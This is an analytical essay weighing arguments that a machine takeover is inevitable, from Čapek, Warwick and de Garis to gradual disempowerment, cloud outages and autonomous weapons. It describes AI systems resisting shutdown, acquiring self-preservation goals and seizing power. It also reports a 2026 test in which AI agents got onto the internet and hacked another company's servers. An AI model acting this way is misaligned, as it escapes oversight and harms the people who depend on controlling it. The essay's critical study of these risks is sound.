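# Is a robot or AI revolt against humanity inevitable? Digital dependence, military automation and the case on each side

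## What a machine revolt would be, and the argument that one must come

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), the play that gave English the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial workers of flesh and blood to serve humanity. The workers gradually realize that people exploit them, form unions and then, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own*, rise up and kill humankind.

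Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether such a revolt could happen outside the theatre, and some engineers have answered that it must. Their main reasons are that people depend more on computers each year and that armed forces are giving machines a growing part in the fighting. Much of the disagreement over their claim comes from imprecise wording.

In a machine revolt, AI systems or robots act against human authority to take power from people, by force or by other means. A takeover is an outcome in which machines hold decisive power and people cannot get it back. A revolt can fail, and a takeover could happen without any machine disobeying an order.

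Machines can cause an active loss of control by working against oversight, such as by hiding what they do or blocking a shutdown. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over decisions one after another until oversight no longer works, even though nothing resists it.

### Four test cases

Suppose a military drone picks the wrong target and kills the soldiers who launched it. The British engineer Kevin Warwick described something close to this in an oral history interview, *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019). He said a fighting machine that learns for itself who its friends are could conclude that its owners are enemies, and that it need not be especially intelligent to do so. He had seen a harmless version of this when students at Reading built a wheeled robot to run a half marathon two metres behind him by following an infrared transmitter on his back. Partway round, the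 robot picked up the sun instead, sped towards it and crashed at the side of the road. It had followed its instructions without doing what its makers wanted. Neither the robot nor the drone takes power from people, however many the drone kills by mistake, so these are failures of control over a single machine and fall well short of a revolt.

Officers who seize a capital with obedient robots have carried out a coup. Power has passed, perhaps for good, from some people to others, and the machines have followed orders. For the losers this may be as bad as anything in Čapek, but it is neither a revolt nor a takeover by machines, because the remedy is to control the officers.

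A society that cannot switch its computers off has a high degree of digital dependence, meaning that it relies on computer systems for functions it could not quickly replace. People can still be in charge of such a society. No modern country could do without electricity for a month, for example, but people still decide where the current goes and what it costs. Passive loss of control begins when the systems also make the decisions and the people nominally responsible can no longer check or reverse them. If those people can never regain that ability, a takeover has occurred, even though the machines did not revolt.

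The last case has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction) got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. Agents that do this have slipped out of control in the active sense, but whether they have also revolted depends on their goal. Seizing servers to stay beyond the operators' reach takes a little power from people, whereas doing it to get a better mark on a test is closer to burglary. Neither is a takeover while the owners can still wipe the machines and start again.

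### Possible, likely, inevitable

Claims about a takeover also come in different strengths, and a writer can slide from one to the next without noticing.

The weakest claim is that a takeover is possible. If "possible" means only that the idea contains no contradiction, a coherent story is enough to establish the claim. Establishing that a takeover is possible in practice also takes evidence, from tests or the field, that machines have the separate skills the story requires.

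Showing that a revolt is likely requires either a record of comparable events or evidence that each step toward a revolt tends to happen. Each additional uncertain step lowers the odds. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

Most warnings are that a takeover is likely unless people act. Supporting such a claim requires evidence that present trends lead to a takeover and that some available action would change the outcome. It is hard to judge afterwards whether the warning was right, because if people act on it and prevent a takeover, it looks like a false alarm.

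An event is inevitable if it will happen whatever people choose. Trends alone cannot show that a revolt is inevitable, because a trend in the use of technology partly reflects people's choices so far. Anyone who claims inevitability has to show that every way of preventing a revolt, such as bans, treaties, safer designs or not buying the machines, would fail or could never be adopted, since a single workable option would refute the claim. Some writers rely instead on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow, but they then have to prove that view.

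### Warwick's argument

Warwick was professor of cybernetics, which he defined as communication and control in humans and machines, at the University of Reading when his book *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* (1997) came out. The next day, he summarized its argument in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, but hold first place on earth because they are the most intelligent. He concluded that machines will take first place because they will become more intelligent than humans.

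An obvious gap in this argument is that people could see a rival coming and get rid of it. Warwick conceded that they could do so with a biological rival. If someone were born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, he wrote, the rest of humanity could drop that person into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. He had to explain why people would not do the same to a machine, and his explanation begins with the fact that firms automate because it is profitable. Andrew (1999), reviewing a revised edition of the book in *In the Mind of the Machine*, picked out its example of computer networks that deal directly on the stock market. These networks pursue a goal, and no human checks what they do because checking would slow them down.

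A network confined to banking and trade has no direct way to hurt anyone, so Warwick added an arms race to his argument. He imagined a defence system that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without human action. If the enemy has one too, the side that fires first gains an advantage, so each side has a reason to let its system decide when to fire and to make it cleverer than the other's. Machines would then direct the war and use people as pawns.

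Warwick gave two reasons why people might not be able to switch the machines off. In wartime, doing so would leave their own side exposed. In peacetime, the system may be too big and people too dependent on it. As early as 1997, he called the internet impossible to switch off. He used the same example in 2019, when he told Abram that the danger was a network to which people had already deferred too much, rather than a single computer with an off switch. The novelist Samuel Butler had worried about dependence on machines in the nineteenth century.

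The argument so far has not given machines any goals of their own. In his book, Warwick fills this gap with something like natural selection. He argues that some machines will modify themselves, and that any that move towards a will to survive are more likely to resist being turned off and so to remain. Andrew also saw the threat in machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation, either from their designers or by evolution, and he gave cruise missiles as an example of machines likely to have some regard for their own survival built in. Later writers have argued for a similar result from the logic of goals. Their thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that the same means are useful for very different final goals.

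The argument then holds that machines able to resist humans would go on to rule them because they would be more intelligent, since machines and networks can keep expanding while a brain has little room to grow. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), Warwick added other advantages: speed, memory, mathematical ability, and senses that detect ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. He expected the result to be a brutal tyranny. In a mailing-list post, Jim Fehlinger (1999) quoted passages from a chapter set in 2050, in which machines force people to work in camps from the age of 12 and send most of them to the incinerator by 27 or 28. Andrew called that chapter a worst case, which seems fair.

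Warwick's certainty varied with the year and the audience. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, quoted him as saying "It's possible. It would be crazy to say it can't happen." By March 1997 he was writing that the human reign "will come to an end". Two years later he told Salon that intelligent machines would "more than likely" surpass people at some point. In *Kevin Warwick*, an undated interview with Christopher, he said that something both more intelligent and more powerful than humans would "most likely" be in control. This is a weaker claim because it makes power a separate condition.

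Warwick also proposed remedies. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* mentions an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty, which would be pointless if the danger were unavoidable. He also hoped his implant experiments would help people keep up with machines by linking their brains to computers. When Abram asked him in 2019 what would secure the better future, he said he did not know, apart from taking the danger seriously and keeping some human involvement in military systems. His position is therefore closer to "likely unless people act" than his book's subtitle suggests.

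Warwick's forecasts have a mixed record. The cover of the 1997 edition, quoted in Vice's *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans*, predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years, but none existed by 2002. The publisher's description said robots might match human intelligence within ten years, which had not happened by 2007. Two other forecasts have yet to expire. The cover gave 10 to 50 years for robots more intelligent than humans, a range that ends in 2047, and Warwick told Salon that computer brains of roughly human power would take 20 to 30 years, a range that ends in 2029. His 1995 prediction that a computer matching some human thinking abilities would exist within 50 years came true early. Sceptics have also been wrong. Vice's columnist joked that his laptop still could not write his article for him, but computers could do so within ten years.

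Warwick's missed dates are a reason to doubt his judgement of how fast machines will develop, and so to distrust the next date he gives. They weaken his argument less, because machines that arrive thirty years late could dominate people just as thoroughly if the rest of his reasoning holds.

Andrew found a deeper fault in Warwick's argument. For most of the book, Warwick treats intelligence as the power to dominate, which makes it trivially true that the most intelligent party dominates. The real question is then whether machines will ever be intelligent in that sense, and being better than people at chess or at proving theorems would not settle it. Andrew also thought Warwick had made the wrong comparison, because a breakaway group of machines would face people working together with all the machines that had not broken away. He thought a takeover "rather less likely" against that opposition.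 His other doubt, that machines had shown nothing like the flexibility of biological adaptation, was more convincing in 1999 than it is in 2026.

### De Garis and the war over building them

Hugo de Garis expected a catastrophe in which the machines might not fire a shot. He ran a group at Utah State University that built artificial brains. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) admitted feeling both religious awe and terror at where the work could lead. He used "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person.

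The figure comes from a calculation in de Garis's later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, which makes 10^16 bit operations per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom and switched each one in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) would perform about 10^40 operations per second, or 10^24 times as many. De Garis expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, a date that has also passed. He accepted that raw speed might not be enough for intelligence.

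De Garis's forecast is mainly political, though. As household robots improve with each model, their owners notice the gap in intelligence closing and begin to ask how intelligent the robots should become. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and regard doing so as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" want to forbid them because nobody can guarantee that an artilect would not treat people as pests. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would rather become artilects themselves. The Terrans have to attack while their only opponents are human, because it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the resulting war to kill billions late in this century.

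In this scenario people kill each other over machines that may not exist yet, so it is not a machine revolt by the definitions above. The risk of extermination alone is enough to start the fighting. De Garis adds to the case for inevitability by arguing that people would not stop building these machines. Robots and artificial brains would become the largest industry in the world, and rivalry between the United States and China would mean that neither defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

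De Garis was not consistent about this conclusion. In the abstract of the conference paper he states that the war will kill billions, but later in the paper he writes that the war "may" come, and later still that it is "likely". In the 2001 book he writes that the rise of brain-like robots "seems unstoppable" unless a mass political movement forms to block it. The Terrans are such a movement, so his forecast contains its own exception. He also lists, among the Cosmists' arguments, the claim that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it", but an outcome that depends on a choice is not inevitable in the sense that matters here.

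De Garis's numbers are also weakly supported. He gets his predicted death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), but no war in the eight decades since 1945 has continued the series. When he asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, they split roughly evenly. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, but it is at least as good a sign that a ban could find support.

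### The reply of Whitby and Oliver

Whitby and Oliver (2000) answered both men directly. They concluded that domination by machines is possible, but neither inevitable nor probable.

They distinguished three kinds of domination. In the tyrannical kind, robots exert power over people directly, as in Warwick's camps. In cultural reliance, people care more about comfort than about controlling their technology, and more or less willingly surrender power to it. In co-evolution, people and machines change together until the dependence on one side, or the usefulness on the other, begins to look like domination. Tyranny would involve an active loss of control and cultural reliance a passive one, while co-evolution could resemble either or become too strange to predict usefully.

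Whitby and Oliver also separated "overtaking" from "takeover". Machines might overtake people in some or all abilities without taking anything from them. An advanced machine culture could, for example, keep away from humans. In his short argument, Warwick goes directly from overtaking to takeover, but Whitby and Oliver denied that the first automatically leads to the second.

Whitby and Oliver agreed with Warwick that a machine takeover was at least possible. The social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) had argued that machines could not seize power without vast knowledge of the real world, a capacity for judgement and a capacity to act together. To acquire the last two, he thought, they would have to become "machine persons" and take a full part in human society, and their rise to power would then look ordinary and even legitimate. In *The possibility of robot domination*, the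 section of their paper that deals with him, Whitby and Oliver accept that acquiring the knowledge would take great resources, but not that it would be impossible. They also saw no reason why purely rational robots could not judge and cooperate well enough to gain power.

Whitby and Oliver's main criticism, in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, is that writers such as Warwick show that a takeover could happen and then speak as if they had shown that it must. The argument lacks a link between intelligence and power, given that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have. It also lacks a motive. Gaining power over people would take robots a great deal of effort, and Whitby and Oliver suspected that writers who assume robots would want it are projecting human motives onto machines. Malevolent people could program robots to want power, but Whitby and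 Oliver regarded human malevolence as a familiar and separate problem.

The point about rulers is weaker than it looks, because Warwick had in mind a gap in intelligence like the one between people and cattle, which is far larger than the differences among people. But humans came to dominate cattle through hands, language, tools and cooperation in large groups as well as intelligence, so the comparison supports Warwick only if machines acquire some equivalent of those other advantages.

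Whitby and Oliver said that Warwick gave intelligence as the only reason machines would tend towards tyranny. This overlooks his argument about machines that resist being switched off. But a machine could resist shutdown without wanting to govern anyone, and Warwick never explained how one would lead to the other.

To judge how probable a takeover is, *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* borrows from criminal investigation and asks how people can avoid giving machines a motive, the means and an opportunity. The suggested precautions include failsafes, "buddy systems", ethical programming and, perhaps most important, people as the final arbiters of decisions. Whitby and Oliver knew that such measures would sometimes fail. They singled out ubiquity, the presence of intelligent devices everywhere, as something that would greatly raise the probability of a takeover, and for that reason they wanted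 close scrutiny of any government order that ties all citizens to a particular technology. (They could not resist adding that a good way to keep technology always with you is to have it implanted, like Warwick.)

This argument is a good answer to the claim that a takeover is inevitable, but a much weaker answer to the claim that one is likely. Whitby and Oliver argued that people would have to make many clearly mistaken choices before a takeover could happen. They trusted those in power to choose better but offered little evidence for that trust. They also concentrated on tyranny and expected that a way of avoiding it would very probably work against the other kinds of domination, which does not follow. Tyranny requires machines to have a motive, which designers may be able to prevent, but cultural reliance requires only that people keep preferring convenience, and none of their individual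 choices has to look like a mistake at the time.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Warwick nor de Garis set out the case for inevitability step by step. To answer these objections, a proponent would have to explain how machines would get the opportunity to revolt, why they would take it, why they would succeed and why nobody would prevent it.

1. **Dependence.** People rely more each year on computer systems for functions that they could not replace quickly, until switching the systems off is no longer a real option.
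2. **Armament.** Armed forces hand more and more of the use of force to machines, including autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention. Rivalry keeps any one country from holding back.
3. **Motive.** Some of these machines will come to pursue aims that set them against human authority. A revolt requires this premise, though a takeover through passive loss of control could do without it.
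4. **Ability.** Machines with such aims will be able to take decisive power and to keep it, even against people who have other machines on their side.
5. **No restraint.** Nothing that people could choose to do, whether by law, treaty, design or refusal, will stop or redirect the process. Without this premise the other four support "likely unless people act" at most.

Therefore machines will take power from people for good, whatever people choose.

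## Whether dependence on digital systems gives machines power

The idea that dependence on machines gives them power is much older than the computer. It appeared in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, who was then running a sheep station, wrote it after reading Charles Darwin. He argued that machines evolve much as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, and that people keep adding parts that let machines regulate themselves. He expected machines eventually to become the superior race, with humans related to them as horses and dogs are to humans.

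Butler's machines gain power without rebelling, as more people spend their lives looking after them. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. Much of the letter is a joke (Butler imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but he ends it by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine and adding that, if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

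Butler's argument does not show that people serve machines. Being unable to give something up shows dependence, but servitude also requires a master who can use that dependence to make people obey. Butler's readers could not have given up wheat, for example, but wheat had no way to make them obey.

Butler later recalled that he wrote this letter before any other part of *Erewhon*, the novel he published in 1872. Its hero reaches a country that scrapped its advanced machinery centuries earlier, after a professor warned that machines would replace humanity. The professor admits that people without any tools would die out within weeks, so he asks his fellow citizens to destroy only the machines they can spare. After some negotiation, they agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. The Erewhonians treat dependence as a matter of degree and choose how much to accept. A rival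 author in the novel answers that machines are extra limbs, which people use as they use an arm. This is an early version of the objection that a machine's power belongs to whoever uses it.

### Drifting into dependence

The later argument is about machines that make decisions, which a steam engine does not. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought it to a wide audience. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read a troubling passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought the bombings were criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

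Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than people. He expected people to let machines take one decision after another because the results were better, without people voluntarily surrendering power or machines seizing it. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently. People could not then switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

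Later writers have added a loss of skill to this sequence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in institutions. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and work around it. Each time they do, the institution gets worse at judging, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the machines' decisions.

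Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with that prospect, but the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described would happen the same way.

The step about convenience is the best supported, since people already follow a navigation app through streets they know. The other steps are weaker. Skills fade, but an organisation can maintain them, as airlines do by making pilots practise flying by hand. Complexity alone does not remove control either, since governments still change power grids and tax codes that no single person understands. The comparison with suicide also assumes that people must either keep every machine running or stop them all at once, but they could replace systems one at a time, though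 this would be slow and expensive. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore holds only if a society has let its skills lapse, cannot check its machines' decisions and has no time to rebuild.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the argument its modern form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term means that people lose influence step by step, without any attack, as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture. Kaczynski had asked why people might be unable to switch the machines off, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why firms and governments serve people in the first place.

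Voting, strikes and consumer choices are part of the answer. The more important part, they argue, is that these institutions cannot work without people. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so the economy needs people both as workers and as customers. A state needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. This gives a government reason to build schools if it wants productive taxpayers, and to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army.

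Automation removes some of a government's reasons to serve its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue comes mainly from AI profits. If machines do the policing, no officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections may continue, but a government loses less by ignoring voters. Competition drives automation because firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster rivals that don't, and states put similar pressure on one another. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, so the switch to machines happens sooner.

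Something similar could happen in culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that killed its followers tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit would weaken if AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves.

They also doubt that one institution could protect people from another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income out of the profits. People would then rely on a government that no longer depended on them, so this income would give them less leverage than their wages did.

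Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people may grow richer while their say in the economy shrinks. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, had earlier predicted the harsher outcome for a completely free market. He added that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" from the work of robots, perhaps for a long while.

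The nearest real cases are rentier states, whose governments get more of their income from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a state can become more independent of its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for a fairly high standard of living but citizens have little political say. Those two countries resemble the milder outcome and are some evidence against the harsher one. Norway also earns a lot from oil and has stayed a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its workers.

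States also serve some people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, likewise argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments could share out the gains through tax credits or a basic income. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners owe their security to younger relatives who still work, pay taxes and staff the police. The example of pensioners cannot settle the matter, because there has never been a democracy in which hardly any voters do these things.

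This dispute could still matter in a very rich economy, even though keeping everyone comfortable would take only a tiny fraction of its output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that growth would make people's needs easy to meet, but argues that an AI with insatiable goals would also want the land, food and energy that people need. Laws that still applied after people had lost their leverage could protect them, but something would have to enforce those laws, and people's safety would then depend on the enforcer's aims.

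The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds the process up. In their account, people who lose their jobs also lose political influence, which permits more automation. But those people can also organise and vote for restrictions, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a good argument against inevitability, and Kulveit and colleagues leave room for it by proposing ways to strengthen human influence. It is less reassuring about the danger, because Jedlička, like de Garis, expects major social conflict along the way.

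### How much people depend on computers now

Most of that process lies in the future, but people already rely heavily on a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly two-thirds of the world market for cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). Microsoft said in January 2026 that businesses paid for more than 450 million subscriptions to its 365 office software, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

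AI use has grown faster than the use of cloud services. In October 2025 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In April of that year Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, estimated that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Both figures are surely higher as of December 2026.

Failures have become more frequent, or at least observers record more of them. Control Plane, a company that tracks cloud outages, counted 62 major ones at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the network company Cloudflare from the start of 2020 to 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express. Of these, 18 occurred in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year in the previous six years. Unplanned outages cost the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million each per year, according to a report by the software firm Splunk,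 summarized in CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

People who use a digital system heavily depend on it only if they cannot quickly replace it. Outages test this because they take the system away without warning.

### Two outages as tests

On Friday 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. WTOP News' *Internet outage latest* (2024) reported that day that courts in Massachusetts had lost about half their workstations and Texas had closed all its driver's licence offices. Four large American airlines stopped flying for a time, and pedestrians waited three hours at the San Ysidro crossing from Mexico, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Internet outage latest*. Hospitals postponed non-urgent surgery, and airport delays lasted for days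 (Axios, 2025). NewsNation's *How Amazon's cloud outage downed much of the internet* put the losses at about $5 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the fix. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the bad file by hand. In the meantime, people found workarounds. Thailand's two largest airports, for example, checked passengers in manually. About ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of the Windows computers it protects were back online.

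The failure of Microsoft 365 in November 2026 is a closer test of the argument, because automatic safeguards made it worse. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a defect had gone unnoticed in the company's gateway servers since July. A routine safety measure then moved traffic from Teams, the meeting software, onto gateway servers that also handled email, while nearly 14% of their capacity was offline. As servers froze, the system redirected their work to healthy ones, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day.

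The failure affected 74 countries and territories. The Straits Times' *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ as outage triggers global chaos* reported that health workers taking emergency calls in Britain could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, and that New Zealand stopped processing visas. One London auditor said the worst part was losing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Most companies nevertheless told reporters that their core systems were still running, according to CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth*. A financial firm in Taiwan confirmed trades by fax. Euronext, which runs several European stock exchanges, asked companies to telephone. The insurer Aviva had rehearsed a failure of similar scale two weeks earlier, and its staff transferred recordings over Bluetooth.

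Recovery again needed people. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers took servers out of service in groups, restarted them, installed a fix, restarted them again and returned them to service. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. An American research institute estimated the damage at nearly $7 billion, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026). That is about 2% of what the world economy produces in a day. Microsoft now plans to divide its network into smaller zones so that a fault spreads less far, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Jedlička's criticism predicts this sort of correction.

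An unrelated fault with more visible effects occurred on 13 November, when a routine router replacement overloaded a system at the US aviation authority and caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Jagran Josh's *Apple, Microsoft, Banks and Airlines Hit By Tech Outages* (2026) reported that the halt lasted four hours, with nearly 25,000 delays and over 9,000 cancellations.

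In all these cases people lost a service for hours or days, fell back on older methods and then restored it. This is evidence that switching off any one large system today would not be ruinous. But each failure left electricity, telephones and most other networks working. A wider or longer failure would use up the fallbacks. Fallbacks also disappear if nobody maintains them, since a bank can confirm a trade by fax, for example, only while both sides still have fax machines.

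### Who gains power from dependence

An outage also differs greatly from an exercise of power. Striking workers return when their employer accepts their terms, but a frozen server has no terms that anyone could accept to restore it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. By that definition, New Zealand's immigration officials lost some control over their work in November 2026 without any machine acquiring it.

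Dependence gives a party power only if it can deliberately withhold a service, restore it in return for obedience, and hold out longer than the people who need it. Governments and companies can do this today. Iran reconnected its citizens to the global internet in the second quarter of 2026 after an 88-day blackout, according to Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026), written for Cloudflare. A government can therefore cut a whole country off from the internet for almost three months, although Warwick had called the internet impossible to switch off. The blackout gave the Iranian state, rather than the network's machines, power over the people who depended on the connection.

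Kaczynski also allowed for a case in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The rest of humanity might fare terribly, but machines would not be in charge, so this would be closer to the coup with obedient robots than to a revolt.

The objection that power belongs to a system's owners holds only while they can change what the system does. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to oversee closely. If that happens, a company's directors could be as dependent on its machines as its customers are, and owning the machines would make little difference.

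Machines depend on people too, as Microsoft's engineers showed when they restarted the servers. Butler concluded that the interests of humans and machines were inseparable. He also saw that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without human labour. After that, shared interests would no longer protect people.

### Whether a loss of control without a motive is a revolt

Dependence on digital systems gives a machine an opportunity to act against people but no motive, to use the crime-prevention terms of *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*.

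Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process they describe does not require AI systems to seize power. Companies turn to AI for profit, states for an advantage over their rivals, and individuals for help or companionship. People's influence over society as a whole can decline even while each AI system does what its operator asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and arising from many agents at once.

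The reply works as a warning about takeover but doesn't support the claim about revolt, because the machines can follow human instructions throughout. Such a passive loss of control becomes a takeover only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar test for permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both their practical influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that test, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules.

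The hardest claim to establish is that a gradual loss of human control would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and their best argument is that a state able to produce its wealth and put down unrest without people would have little to fear from them. In the past, people who lost political influence could still strike, refuse orders or overthrow the government, because the government needed workers and its soldiers were human. Whether people could regain control therefore depends heavily on how much of the work of soldiers and police passes to machines.

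## How far armed forces are automating the use of force

Weapons that kill without a further human decision are older than computers. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, and for that reason Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts it as an autonomous weapon, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). But a mine cannot search for targets. The armament premise concerns machines that search for targets, choose among them and attack, so it depends on how many of these tasks people still do.

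### The steps of an attack

An attacker has to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack, strike, and then check whether another strike is needed. Officers call this sequence a kill chain.

Machines now help with every step, though more with some than others. Image-recognition software searches drone video and satellite images for vehicles and people and labels what it finds. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist writes that software is taking over navigation, target recognition, tracking and the final approach during the strike. Software can also do part of the damage assessment by comparing images from before and after.

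Deciding whether to attack is the hardest step to hand over to a machine. The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, according to Anews. Besides recognizing a truck, someone has to judge the military value of destroying it and who might be nearby.

The steps don't all have to happen in one machine. A program at headquarters might pick out a building from thousands of images, and a pilot might then fly over and bomb it. The aircraft would not be an autonomous weapon, but software would have done most of the choosing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

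### One drone strike in three versions

Suppose a drone unit wants to destroy fuel trucks on a road behind enemy lines.

With a human in the loop, a pilot watching the drone's video judges that a truck belongs to the enemy and marks it. The drone may steer itself over the last few hundred metres, but it attacks only that truck. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If the enemy jams the radio link before the pilot has chosen a target, the drone does not attack.

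With a human on the loop, the drone finds the truck itself and signals that it will attack in ten seconds. The attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. A broken radio link now lets the attack proceed instead of preventing it, because she can no longer call the drone off. Designers can avoid this by making the drone abort whenever it loses contact.

With humans out of the loop, the crew loads a map of the road and a program that recognizes fuel trucks, launches the drone and turns to other work. The drone attacks the first thing that matches. The crew may not know which truck it will hit, or when. If the first match is a milk tanker, nobody is watching to notice the mistake. People still choose the road, the type of target and the moment of launch.

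The hardware could be identical in the second and third versions, with only a software setting to separate them.

### What pushes armies towards autonomy

Jamming is the most concrete pressure towards automation. A radio-controlled drone needs a link to its pilot, and both armies in Ukraine try to cut it. They first responded by letting an algorithm guide the drone over the "last mile" if the signal failed, after a pilot had chosen the target. A drone that chooses its own target does not need the link, and dev.ua points out that this leaves electronic warfare with nothing to suppress. Both sides also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable adds weight and reduces range.

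Speed matters most in defence. Since at least the 1980s, some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode for threats that arrive too fast for people to respond. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described these systems in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. Once a warship's crew switches the mode on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles. Armed forces have seldom used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents, such as when Patriot batteries fired on friendly forces in 2003. Speed is a weaker reason to automate an attack on a fuel truck, because the truck will still be on the road half a minute later.

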